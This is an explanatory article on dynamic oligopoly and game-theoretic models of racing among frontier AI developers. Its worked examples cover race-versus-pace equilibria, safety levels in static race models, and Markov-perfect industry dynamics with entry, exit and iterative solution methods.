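# Dynamic oligopoly models of competition among frontier AI developers

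## What is a dynamic oligopoly, and why model AI developers as one?

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider what the others will do. It is dynamic when the choices firms make now change the conditions under which all of them compete later. For example, a factory that opens this year will still be there next year, and a firm that improves its product raises the standard its rivals must beat. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) traces the study of dynamic oligopoly to 1965, when the game theorist Reinhard Selten worked out how firms would set prices over a fixed number of periods. Recently, a small group of economists has applied the same tools to frontier developers, or labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The economists want to know how fast the labs will develop AI,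 how much care they will take, and how many will remain.

### Two labs and one decision

Suppose two equally strong labs must each choose whether to race or pace for the coming year. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing no faster than safety work advances. The profits in the table are invented, with lab A's first and lab B's second.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
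| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A strategy is a complete plan of what to do in a game, and here it is just the choice to race or pace. Whatever the other does, A and B each earn one more by racing, so both race. This is a Nash equilibrium, a stable outcome in which neither player gains by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its plan. Such an outcome need not be good for the players. Here each earns 2, but each would have earned 3 if both had paced.

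The game can also have more than one equilibrium. If racing by either lab creates a 40 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out both labs' profits, every expected payoff outside the top left corner of the table falls to 60 percent of its old value. A lab that races alone now expects 2.4, which is less than the 3 it gets when both labs pace. But if the rival races, racing still beats pacing, by 1.2 to 0.6. Both labs pacing and both labs racing are therefore equilibria, and each lab's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

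The heads of two labs have described their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Racing to Ruin* that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that it would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

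### Adding time

AI labs compete repeatedly, and conditions change between one round and the next. The *state* is the set of facts at a given moment that matter for the future. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the state consists of three numbers: the capability of each of two firms, and a safety threshold that rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve. The higher of the two capabilities is the *capability frontier*, and the danger depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold. In models of ordinary industries, the state includes other variables, such as product quality or *capacity*, which for an AI lab means the chips, data centres and power it can use to train and run models.

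The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) distinguishes static decisions, which leave the state unchanged and affect only current profit, from dynamic ones, which also affect later profit. In its main example, a firm's price is static and its investment in quality is dynamic. An AI lab's price for access to a model this month might be static if low prices do not win lasting customers, while a training run is clearly dynamic.

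Firms care less about later profit than about present profit, and *discounting* puts a number on it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a profit of 100 next year counts as 90 today, and a profit of 100 the year after counts as 81. The *continuation value* of a state is the expected discounted profit a firm can look forward to from there. In the first table, before the disaster came in, two labs that pace for ever earn 3 a year each, which at a discount factor of 0.9 is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. Two labs that race for ever get 2 a year, worth 20. When the state can change, the value V of a state x satisfies an equation that economists call the Bellman equation:

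V(x) = the maximum, over the firm's possible actions, of [profit now + β × expected V(next state)]

Here β is the discount factor, and the firm takes its rivals' strategies as given. A lab may spend heavily and make a loss today because the second term more than offsets the loss.

The models represent the risk of disaster with a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year and makes the probability of catastrophe in that year 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. A hazard affects a firm's calculations much as discounting does, since profit after a disaster is worth nothing. At Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year, an endless profit of 1 a year is worth about 33. A lasting hazard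 of 1 percent a month reduces that to less than 7, because the two rates add up to 15 percent a year and 1/0.15 is about 6.7. Unlike the discount rate, the hazard depends on how labs behave, and one lab's recklessness raises it for the others.

### Plans that depend on what has happened

When the game is repeated, a lab's strategy can depend on what both labs did in earlier years. Suppose the labs play the game in the first table every year, without the disaster, and each follows the rule of pacing as long as both have always paced, but racing forever once either has raced. A lab that sticks to the rule can expect a total discounted payoff of 30. A lab that breaks it gets 4 this year and 2 in every later year, for a total of 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, so neither lab breaks it. By the same calculation, the rule sustains pacing only if the discount factor is at least one half.

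This pair of rules is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* (SPE), meaning that no firm gains by departing from its strategy after any history, including histories that would never occur if every firm followed its strategy. This requirement rules out empty threats. A lab might threaten to race into near-certain disaster if its rival ever pulls ahead, but it would not want to carry out the threat if that happened, and a rival that sees this will ignore it. The threat to race forever in the example is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

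A *Markov strategy* depends only on past events that are still relevant to payoffs (Maskin and Tirole, 2001, *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I*). A lab follows one if it pauses while the frontier is more than two units above safety and otherwise races. Racing because the other lab broke its word three years ago is not a Markov strategy unless the breach is reflected in the current state. In a *Markov-perfect equilibrium* (MPE), every firm uses a Markov strategy and none can gain by switching to another strategy, whatever the state. In *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* (Abbring, Campbell and Yang, 2026), for example, a firm deciding whether to enter the market considers only market conditions and the technology of any firm already there. A firm deciding whether to stay also considers its own technology. Because a firm's name is irrelevant to payoffs, firms in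 the same position follow the same rule in this model.

Every MPE is also an SPE, but many SPEs are not Markov. In the repeated table, the labs face identical profits each year, so the state never changes and a past breach doesn't affect future payoffs. The only MPE is to race every year, at any discount factor. The pacing agreement isn't Markov because it relies on the labs responding to past breaches. Aguirregabiria and colleagues give practical reasons why economists rely so heavily on MPE. It greatly reduces the number of equilibria and makes them easier to compute, but it can miss forms of cooperation that rest on reputation or promises. MPE still allows for restraint in a richer model, where racing changes the state (a higher capability, a frontier further above safety) and a Markov strategy can respond to that change. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out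 the Markov-perfect equilibria first and then ask separately what could happen in any SPE.

### Choosing once, committing to a path, responding to the state

Models of technological rivalry differ in how much a firm can react to its rivals. In the patent-race models that Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz published around 1980, each firm chooses its investment once, at the start. The AI race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman has the same form. In Reinganum's 1982 model, firms can vary their spending over time but commit to the whole schedule at the start, which economists call an open-loop strategy. In a closed-loop strategy, a firm decides as it goes, based on every firm's current position.

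*Dynamic Game Results of the Acquisition of New Technology*, which analyses two firms that choose prices and productive capacity, illustrates an open-loop strategy with a union contract that obliges a firm to keep its entire workforce whatever its competitor later does. Under a closed-loop strategy, the firm would keep adjusting to its competitor. If the labs in the repeated table had to commit to a full schedule on the first day, both would choose racing, because it gives a higher payoff each year whatever the other lab's schedule. Pacing was possible only because each lab could see what the other had done and respond.

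How much it matters whether firms commit to a path or respond to events depends on the number of firms. When one of a thousand small firms changes course, the others are barely affected, so one would expect them to react very little and the two approaches to produce about the same outcome. Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Equilibria in Dynamic Games with Many Players*, examine when that expectation is correct. There is little reason to expect the same result with three or four firms.

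Some effects appear only when a model lets firms respond to one another, rather than make a single choice. One is that a lead can discourage a rival. If the leader is close to the finish, another dollar of research adds little to the follower's chance of winning, so the follower may cut back or give up. A firm that foresees this has a reason to spend early to open a gap. This is *preemption*, acting early to change what a rival will find worth doing. The models of Fudenberg and co-authors (1983) and Harris and Vickers (1985, 1987), in which firms watch one another's progress, cover preemption, discouragement and leapfrogging, where the follower jumps ahead.

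Capacity also lasts for years. In the survey's simplest rule for a stock of capital, next year's stock equals what remains of this year's after wear, plus new investment. A data centre therefore remains part of the state, where it affects what its owner can do and what a rival thinks is worth building. The money spent on it may be a *sunk cost*, which the firm cannot recover if it leaves the market.

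Firms also leave the market. Abbring and colleagues consider two firms that would both lose money if both stayed, although either would make a profit alone. Each would prefer the other to leave, and each firm's best choice depends on which has the better technology. In their model, a firm receives nothing when it exits. Other models include a *scrap value*, the amount an exiting firm receives for its assets.

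For safety, the most important feature of a dynamic model is that a rival can respond to a slowdown. In a one-shot game, a lab that slows down can only hope its rival does the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, a lab that stops knows its rival will see it stop, and once the technology is dangerous enough, the rival's best response is to stop as well.

### Why frontier AI fits the description

There are few developers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, describes the market for foundation models, the large general models behind AI products, as "highly oligopolistic", even though the number of developers at its frontier of price and performance rose from two to eight in three years. (A firm can reach that frontier with a cheap model of middling ability, so the eight are not all at the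 frontier of capability.)

Spending is large and much of it is hard to recover. By the same account, the five largest US technology firms put $400 billion into capital expenditure in 2025, though the figure covers more than AI. Products age quickly. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. The lead also changes often, and developers typically stay on the price and performance frontier for only a few months.

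In a static model, this turnover would make the market look competitive, and it may be for now. The OECD economists think it matters more whether the market will stay open to challengers, given how concentrated chips, cloud computing and data are. That depends on how the state evolves, so it can't be studied in a model without one.

The last feature, a danger that all the firms share, is unusual for an industry. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing the frontier. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. These statements suggest that the firms regard the danger as a common one, though they don't measure how large it is. In the models, one disaster ends the profits of every firm, including those that were careful.

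### What the AI models borrow, and what they leave out

Economists who study competition among AI developers draw on three older types of model. Patent-race models explain how the hope of inventing something first drives research spending. Capacity games deal with firms that build production capacity before they compete, partly to influence how much their rivals then build. Markov-perfect industry models follow a whole market over time as firms invest, enter and leave.

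Few AI papers combine these features. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) builds on patent races and the theory of when to make an irreversible investment to study two players deciding when to deploy a very powerful system. The labs in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* adjust their speed at every moment, but they have no direct development costs and build no capacity. Gan includes computing power, but it grows on a fixed schedule that no lab chooses. Abbring and colleagues combine entry costs, exit and improving technology, but theirs is a general model of two firms with no shared disaster, and the firms cannot choose how fast their technology improves.

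A model can also change over time without being dynamic in the strategic sense, if its players cannot respond to the changes. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, capability rises, safety knowledge accumulates and the hazard shifts from month to month. Yet each lab chooses one constant share of its computing power for capability research, so it cannot speed up if it falls behind or ease off if it gets ahead. Gan acknowledges this and lists observable leads among the things that could alter the results. A chapter of *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) on the race between attack and defence in finance takes a similar approach. Capabilities build up according to differential equations while the players' actions stay constant, and the chapter explicitly does not claim a closed-loop equilibrium.

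Other models have a sequence of moves without a continuing rivalry. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), an AI provider invests in safety before bargaining with client firms over access fees. The clients make their own safety investments and then compete for customers. Economists solve such a game by working backwards from the last stage. Later movers respond to earlier ones, but there are no repeated rounds in which a firm could gain or lose a lead. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to a continuing rivalry because it has two periods. A developer's choices in the first, including how open to make its model, determine whether it can win the second. A developer that will lose the second period anyway does best to take what profit it can in the first, a strategy the paper calls "harvest".

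*Racing to Ruin* is much simpler than Gan's model. Each lab advances at a fixed speed and makes one irreversible decision, when to stop. But each can see whether the other has stopped and act accordingly, so the labs respond to one another in a way that Gan's labs never do.

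## What do static race models predict about safety and the number of rivals?

In a static race model, each competitor chooses once how careful to be. One of them then wins, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster. Nobody can slow down, speed up or drop out along the way. Because these models are so simple, they make definite predictions about how safe the winner will be and what happens as the number of rivals grows.

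### A race in which the highest score wins

The best-known static race model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

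A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, a measure of how much it minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by going below s − D. It would then win, with an expected payoff of just under s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

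s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

If the leader is ahead by less than e, it chooses a safety level of D/e, where D is its lead, because any higher level would tempt the second team to overtake. With a larger lead, or one equal to e, it takes every precaution and its safety is 1, the maximum. A leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 when e = 1, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster, and 0.6 when e = 0.5.

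The result assumes the second team stays as careful as it can while keeping level with the leader. When e is below 1, other equilibria exist. In the example with e = 0.5, the second team could drop all precautions because it expects to lose, and the leader would then have to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives the safest of these outcomes.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

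Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know less. In one version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They argue that this resembled AI research at the time, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

In this version, all the teams choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if the team wins, which is an expected loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. The expected loss shrinks as the number of teams grows, while the gain stays the same, because a team that will probably lose has little reason to worry about its own AI's safety.

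In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability x. It chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1, so less capable teams take more risk. The table shows the average chance of disaster under the paper's formulas for some sample values.

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
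| **5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5** | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| **5 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5** | 80% | 86% | 83% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Public knowledge of every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own when enmity and μ are both low, as in the bottom half of the table, but it is more dangerous when μ is high. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. With public knowledge, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, which happens more often.

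A high μ means that differences in capability matter more than what a team can gain by skipping precautions. Raising μ or lowering enmity reduces the danger in all three versions. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions.

More teams generally make the race more dangerous. If capabilities are public, the average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1), so adding teams usually makes the race closer. If no capabilities are known, adding teams raises the danger once n is large enough for teams to cut safety. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to cut safety. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

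The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as possible, because even the smallest lead in score wins outright. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for countries racing to adopt a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance does more to raise the probability of winning. A market in which several labs can prosper would be less decisive than the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

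Firms can also lower the stakes by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge by every firm to donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If the firms pledge a share τ of the prize, and e′ measures how much they mind the money going to those causes, their effective enmity falls to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τe′). For example, if firms with e = 1 pledge half the prize and value a donated prize at 60 percent of one they keep (e′ = 0.4), their effective enmity is 0.625, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues find that a pledge made before a leader emerges can often bring full safety and leave every firm better off. The pledge takes effect only if all competitors sign, and a winner powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings might break it.

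### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Armstrong and colleagues' model treats capability as a matter of luck. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead have each firm divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

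*Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026; April seminar version) models a race in which each firm finishes at a random time. The chance of catastrophe depends on the ratio of speed to safety at the firm that finishes first. A catastrophe imposes a large loss on all firms; otherwise, the winner takes a prize.

More rivals affect a firm's choice between speed and safety in two opposing ways. Each firm has less influence on who wins, which weakens its motive to race. But each firm is also less likely to win, and its own carelessness matters only if it does, so it has less reason to be careful. If one of n equal firms becomes 1 percent faster, its chance of winning rises by about (1/n)(1 − 1/n) percentage points, which is 0.25 for two firms and 0.09 for ten. The chance that its own safety level will matter falls proportionally more, from 50 percent with two firms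 to 10 percent with ten. Adding rivals therefore weakens the motive to be careful more than the motive to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that spreading a fixed pool of industry resources over more firms raises both total speed and the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives.

They also identify a critical market size above which a firm's expected payoff from achieving AGI changes from positive to negative, yet firms race anyway. Dziuda explains, in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

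A small example shows how these results fit together. (The numbers and the formula for risk are invented.) Each firm i gives a share q_i of its resources to speed, and q_i is also the chance of catastrophe if that firm wins. The prize is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs every firm 1. A firm that put everything into speed would reach AGI at a rate of r a year, and firms discount the future at a rate of ρ. Firm i's expected payoff is

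[r q_i(1 − q_i) − r × (sum of all firms' q²)] / [ρ + r × (sum of all firms' q)]

The top line is the rate at which the firm can expect to win the prize, minus the rate at which it can expect to suffer a catastrophe caused by any firm, itself included. The bottom line adds the discount rate to the rate at which some firm finishes. With ρ at 5 percent, the equilibrium in which all the firms choose the same share looks like this:

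| Firms | Chance of catastrophe on arrival, r = 5% | Chance of catastrophe on arrival, r = 50% | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 23.9% | 21.4% | positive |
| **3** | 25.0% | 25.0% | zero |
| **5** | 26.7% | 28.2% | negative |

The critical number of firms here is three. With five firms and r = 5 percent, each expects to lose 0.07 by racing. If one firm invested nothing in speed while the others kept racing, it would expect to lose 0.14, because it would give up its chance at the prize and still be exposed to its rivals' mistakes.

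The table also shows the effect of a tenfold increase in each firm's resources. In both the example and the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources always bring AGI sooner. They make its arrival safer below the critical size and more dangerous above it. With two firms, AGI is worth having on average, so each firm puts some of its resources into speed just to bring the date forward. This motive weakens when extra resources bring the date forward anyway, so a larger share goes to safety. With five firms, the average firm would rather AGI came later, so it holds back a little on speed. Extra resources shorten the wait, which weakens this restraint.

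In a market with few firms, a limit on computing power could therefore slow the race but make each firm less careful. Nobody has measured the quantities that determine whether a real market is above or below the critical number of firms. In the example, that number is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to the loss, so it is 12 if the prize is ten times the loss and 2.1 if the loss is ten times the prize.

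The effect of a larger loss can also depend on what the players choose. In Tan's model, they choose when to deploy. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff and cancels out of that decision, so a worse catastrophe doesn't change when they deploy. In the example above, each firm chooses how safe its own system would be, and tripling the loss with five firms and r = 5 percent cuts the chance of catastrophe from about 27 percent to 14 percent.

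Even the claim that more rivals mean more danger depends on the model's design. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) has players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes each player less reckless. Polborn also worked on the 2026 model, in which spreading resources over more firms has the opposite effect.

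Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider several policies, including mergers and a publicly supported project that puts safety first. A firm can sometimes benefit from committing credibly to a slower, safer plan, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. According to an account from the Harris School of Public Policy, the same logic may explain why AI executives call for regulation while investing billions, because common rules would ease the pressure on each of them to sacrifice safety. The model shows that such calls can be both sincere and self-interested, but it can't establish that the executives' actual calls are both. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

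### When customers and penalties reward safety

In all these races, safety slows a firm down, and a disaster harms everyone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* changes both assumptions. It covers lesser failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophes. The failure harms the firm that deployed the chatbot, through a damaged reputation or a regulatory penalty.

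The AI provider and its client firms can each pay for extra safety training. More training data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns, and fewer accidents lower a client's cost per unit sold. A client with lower costs sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals.

Suppose two clients each have a unit cost of 0.4 and sell products that are moderately close substitutes. With 1,000 consumers, and leaving aside the provider's fee, the paper's formula gives each client a profit of 57.6. Safety training would cut a client's unit cost to 0.3. If only one client trains, it earns 86.0 before the cost of training and the other earns 51.4. If both train, each earns 78.4 before that cost. At a price of 25, training raises each client's profit whatever the other does, so both buy it and each ends up with 53.4, less than the original 57.6. This is the same trap as in the first table of racing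 and pacing, except that here competition makes the products safer. More generally, the paper finds that competing clients tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

The provider's safety training benefits all its clients, but the provider bargains with each of them over the fee and captures only part of the gain, so it may invest too little in safety. Frontier developers that sell access to their models are in this position. In the main version of the model, the provider pays nothing for accidents, though the paper reports similar results when it is liable for them. A legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

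Competition between AI firms can therefore increase or reduce safety, depending largely on who bears the losses when something goes wrong and on whether taking care attracts customers or causes a firm to lose the race. None of these models combines the two pressures, but a frontier developer may face both at once if its business clients avoid unreliable chatbots and a rival is close behind in the race to a more powerful system. The developer could respond by spending heavily to prevent failures its customers notice and too little to prevent those that would harm everyone.

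### What a single choice rules out

Armstrong and colleagues describe how teams might reach equilibrium: one team reduces its safety slightly, and the others respond, until no team wants to go further. Their formulas give only the equilibrium itself, but they mention a dynamic process in a footnote as a possible refinement.

Leads in their model are also permanent. If a follower narrowed the gap from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety at e = 1 would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, but in the model this would have to be a new race. A leader that saw the follower catching up might spend more on research to protect its lead, or become less careful well before the gap closed. The model excludes both responses because capability is fixed and each team acts once.

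A firm in a static model can decline to take part, but it can't start racing and then leave when its prospects worsen. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms keep racing above the critical size because each takes its rivals' speed as given. If firms could leave partway through, the remaining firms would face fewer rivals and might choose differently, and a firm considering leaving would have to account for that.

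Firms also can't punish a rival, because the game ends once they have chosen. The lack of punishment matters most for the prediction about information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing a rival's capability can only make the race more dangerous than if no team knew anything. But in the repeated game of racing and pacing, restraint was possible because firms could see what their rivals did. Gan reports a similar result from Fudenberg and Koh's work, where pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

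## How is a Markov-perfect model of an industry built and solved?

A static race ends once every firm has made its choice, so economists mostly use a different framework to follow firms that invest year after year, fall behind, give up or arrive late. Ericson and Pakes set it out in *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (1995), and most empirical studies of dynamic games in industrial economics fit within it, according to Aguirregabiria and colleagues. Its equations are too complicated to solve on paper, so Pakes and McGuire gave an algorithm for solving them by computer in *Computing Markov-Perfect Nash Equilibria* (1994). The solution is a rule for each firm that specifies how much it invests in each state and whether it enters or leaves. From these rules, an economist can calculate the probability that the industry will have a given number of firms at any later date.

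### The parts of the model

Each firm has a level i, a whole number that measures how good its product is or how cheaply it can produce. For an AI lab, i could be the capability of its best model. The industry's state s is a list of how many firms are at each level. If two labs are at level 7 and one is at level 5, the state is the same no matter which lab is at level 5.

A firm's profit within a period, π(i, s), depends on its own level and the industry's state. Typically, firms sell products of different quality, and each firm sets its price as a best response to the others' prices. The economist can calculate these profits for every state before solving for investment. This shortcut works only if prices don't affect future states, so it would fail for a lab that sells access cheaply to collect data for its next model.

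The firm also chooses how much to invest, x, which may raise its level by one. In Pakes and McGuire's example, the probability of success is ax/(1 + ax), where a measures how productive investment is. If a is 0.25, spending 1 gives a 20 percent chance of success, 2 gives 33 percent and 4 gives 50 percent. A firm that spends nothing can't advance. For a lab, x is what it spends on research and training runs, and a run may fail to improve on the last model. In the basic version, the result arrives one period later. Other versions, such as Besanko and Doraszelski's, use capacity instead of quality as the firm's state.

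Levels can also fall. Pakes and McGuire (2001), in *Stochastic Algorithms, Symmetric Markov Perfect Equilibrium, and the 'Curse' of Dimensionality*, describe a common shock that lowers every firm's level at once, for example because competition from outside the industry has improved. A firm's level therefore measures its advantage over the alternatives outside the industry. For the leading labs, that alternative might be a free, downloadable model. If the free model improves in half of all periods and a lab's investment succeeds 20 percent of the time, the lab rises a level with probability 0.1, stays where it is with probability 0.5 and falls a level with probability 0.4.

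The common shock is the only event that hits every firm at once, and the firms' actions don't affect its probability. An economist would have to extend the framework to include a disaster that reckless labs make more likely.

An incumbent can leave the industry for good and collect its scrap value φ. For an AI lab, this is what a buyer would pay for its chips, its data-centre leases and perhaps its models. In each period, one potential entrant decides whether to pay an entry cost, which for a lab would cover its first large computing cluster and its first competitive model. If it pays, it begins competing one period later at a fixed starting level. Levels are measured relative to the outside alternative, so a fixed starting level means that new entrants' products improve over time as fast as that alternative does. Pakes and McGuire note that entry would otherwise eventually stop for good.

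An incumbent's value then satisfies this Bellman equation:

V(i, s) = the larger of φ and {π(i, s) + the maximum over x of [−cx + β × expected V(i′, s′)]}

Here c is the cost of a unit of investment, β is the discount factor, and i′ and s′ are the firm's level and the industry's state in the next period. The expected value depends on the firm's own luck, the common shock, and what rivals and potential entrants do. A firm must therefore know its rivals' strategies to solve its own problem, but rivals find their strategies by solving the same equation. A symmetric MPE is a single value function and a single set of rules that solve every firm's problem at once.

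Ericson and Pakes show that in any equilibrium of their model, the number of active firms has an upper limit. The industry eventually moves among a fixed set of states, and how often it visits each one in the long run doesn't depend on where it began. An early lead may be very profitable, but it has no effect on the distant future. A model in which the first lab to reach some level of capability leads forever would need a different assumption.

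### Two labs that start level

A small example with invented numbers uses that different assumption and leaves out almost everything else. Two tied labs earn 4 each per period. Each period, a lab can invest 1 for a 20 percent chance of a breakthrough. If only one lab succeeds, it becomes the permanent leader and earns 6 per period, while the other earns 1. If both succeed or both fail, they remain tied. The discount factor is 0.9.

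A lab that looks only one period ahead doesn't invest. If its rival doesn't invest, investing gives the lab a 20 percent chance of earning 2 more next period, which is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.36 today. If the rival does invest, the gain is about 0.4. Both gains are less than the cost of investing, which is 1.

A lab that looks further ahead values the leader's position at 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 and the follower's at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If both labs invest whenever they are tied, each becomes the sole winner with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the sole loser with the same probability. They stay tied with probability 0.68. The value V of being tied is then

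V = 4 − 1 + 0.9 × (0.16 × 60 + 0.16 × 10 + 0.68 × V), which gives V ≈ 33.7.

To check that this is an equilibrium, it is enough to see whether a lab gains by departing from its strategy once and then returning to it. A lab that skips investment for one period saves 1 but cannot win in that period, and it falls behind with probability 0.2. It expects

4 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 33.7) ≈ 30.1,

which is 3.6 less than it would get by investing. Both labs investing is therefore an MPE.

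If neither lab could invest, each would be worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40, so both would be better off. But when investment is possible, staying idle isn't an equilibrium. If one lab invests once while the other does nothing, it expects

3 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40) = 42.6,

which is more than 40. With these numbers, investing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the MPE in which both invest is the only one.

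Racing lowers each lab's value by 6.3. About 2.6 of that is investment spending, and the rest arises because a leader and a follower together earn 7 a period, while two tied labs together earn 8. As in the repeated game of racing and pacing, both labs would do better if they agreed to hold back, but Markov strategies can't sustain that agreement.

### What exit does to the race

Now suppose a lab can leave and receive a scrap value of 12, and that a leader without a rival earns 9 a period instead of 6. A follower is worth only 10 if it stays, so it leaves as soon as it falls behind, and the leader becomes a monopolist worth 90. The option to exit raises the follower's value by only 2 but the leader's by 30, so the gain from leading rather than following rises from 60 − 10 = 50 to 90 − 12 = 78.

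Each tied lab therefore has more reason to invest, because skipping one investment costs it 6.6 instead of 3.6. The value of being tied rises to about 45.6 for each lab, more than the 40 it would earn by sharing the market peacefully forever. The labs gain because one will probably end up with the whole market, and this gain may be at customers' expense.

A scrap value of 9 would change none of this, because the follower would stay. At 11 the follower leaves, and the gain from leading jumps to 79. A small rise in what a failing lab can get for its chips could thus make the race much more intense if it makes the follower leave.

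### Iterating to a fixed point

The example was easy to solve because only the tied state required a decision, and a single equation gave its value. In the full model, each state's value depends on the values of many others. The usual method is to guess all the values, work out what firms would do if the guess were correct, calculate new values from those decisions, and repeat. When another round changes nothing, the values and decisions are consistent with each other and form a fixed point, which here is an MPE.

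The table applies the method to the first version of the two labs, starting from the guess that neither lab invests and each is worth 40. In each round, the higher of the last two numbers becomes the next guess, and each lab expects its rival to do whatever was best in the previous round.

| Round | Guessed value of being tied | Rival expected to invest? | Value if the lab invests | Value if it doesn't |
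|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40.0 | no | 42.6 | 40.0 |
| **2** | 42.6 | yes | 39.2 | 36.5 |
| **3** | 39.2 | yes | 37.0 | 34.0 |
| **4** | 37.0 | yes | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| **Settled** | 33.7 | yes | 33.7 | 30.1 |

In the first round, the lab sees a chance to pull ahead of an idle rival. In the second, it accounts for the rival reasoning the same way, and its value drops. Each later round reduces the remaining error by almost 40 percent, and after ten rounds the value is within about 0.1 of the solution.

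The Pakes–McGuire algorithm does the same for a whole industry. It goes through every state and finds the best investment, exit and entry decisions given its current estimates. These decisions determine how likely the industry is to move from each state to every other, and the algorithm uses those probabilities to update its estimates.

If rivals' strategies were fixed, a firm's values would have only one solution, and repeated updating would reach it. In a game, rivals' strategies also change from round to round, so the estimates could in principle cycle without converging. Pakes and McGuire say they can't guarantee convergence in advance, although they had no trouble getting it in practice. Once the algorithm has stopped, they can check whether the result is an equilibrium.

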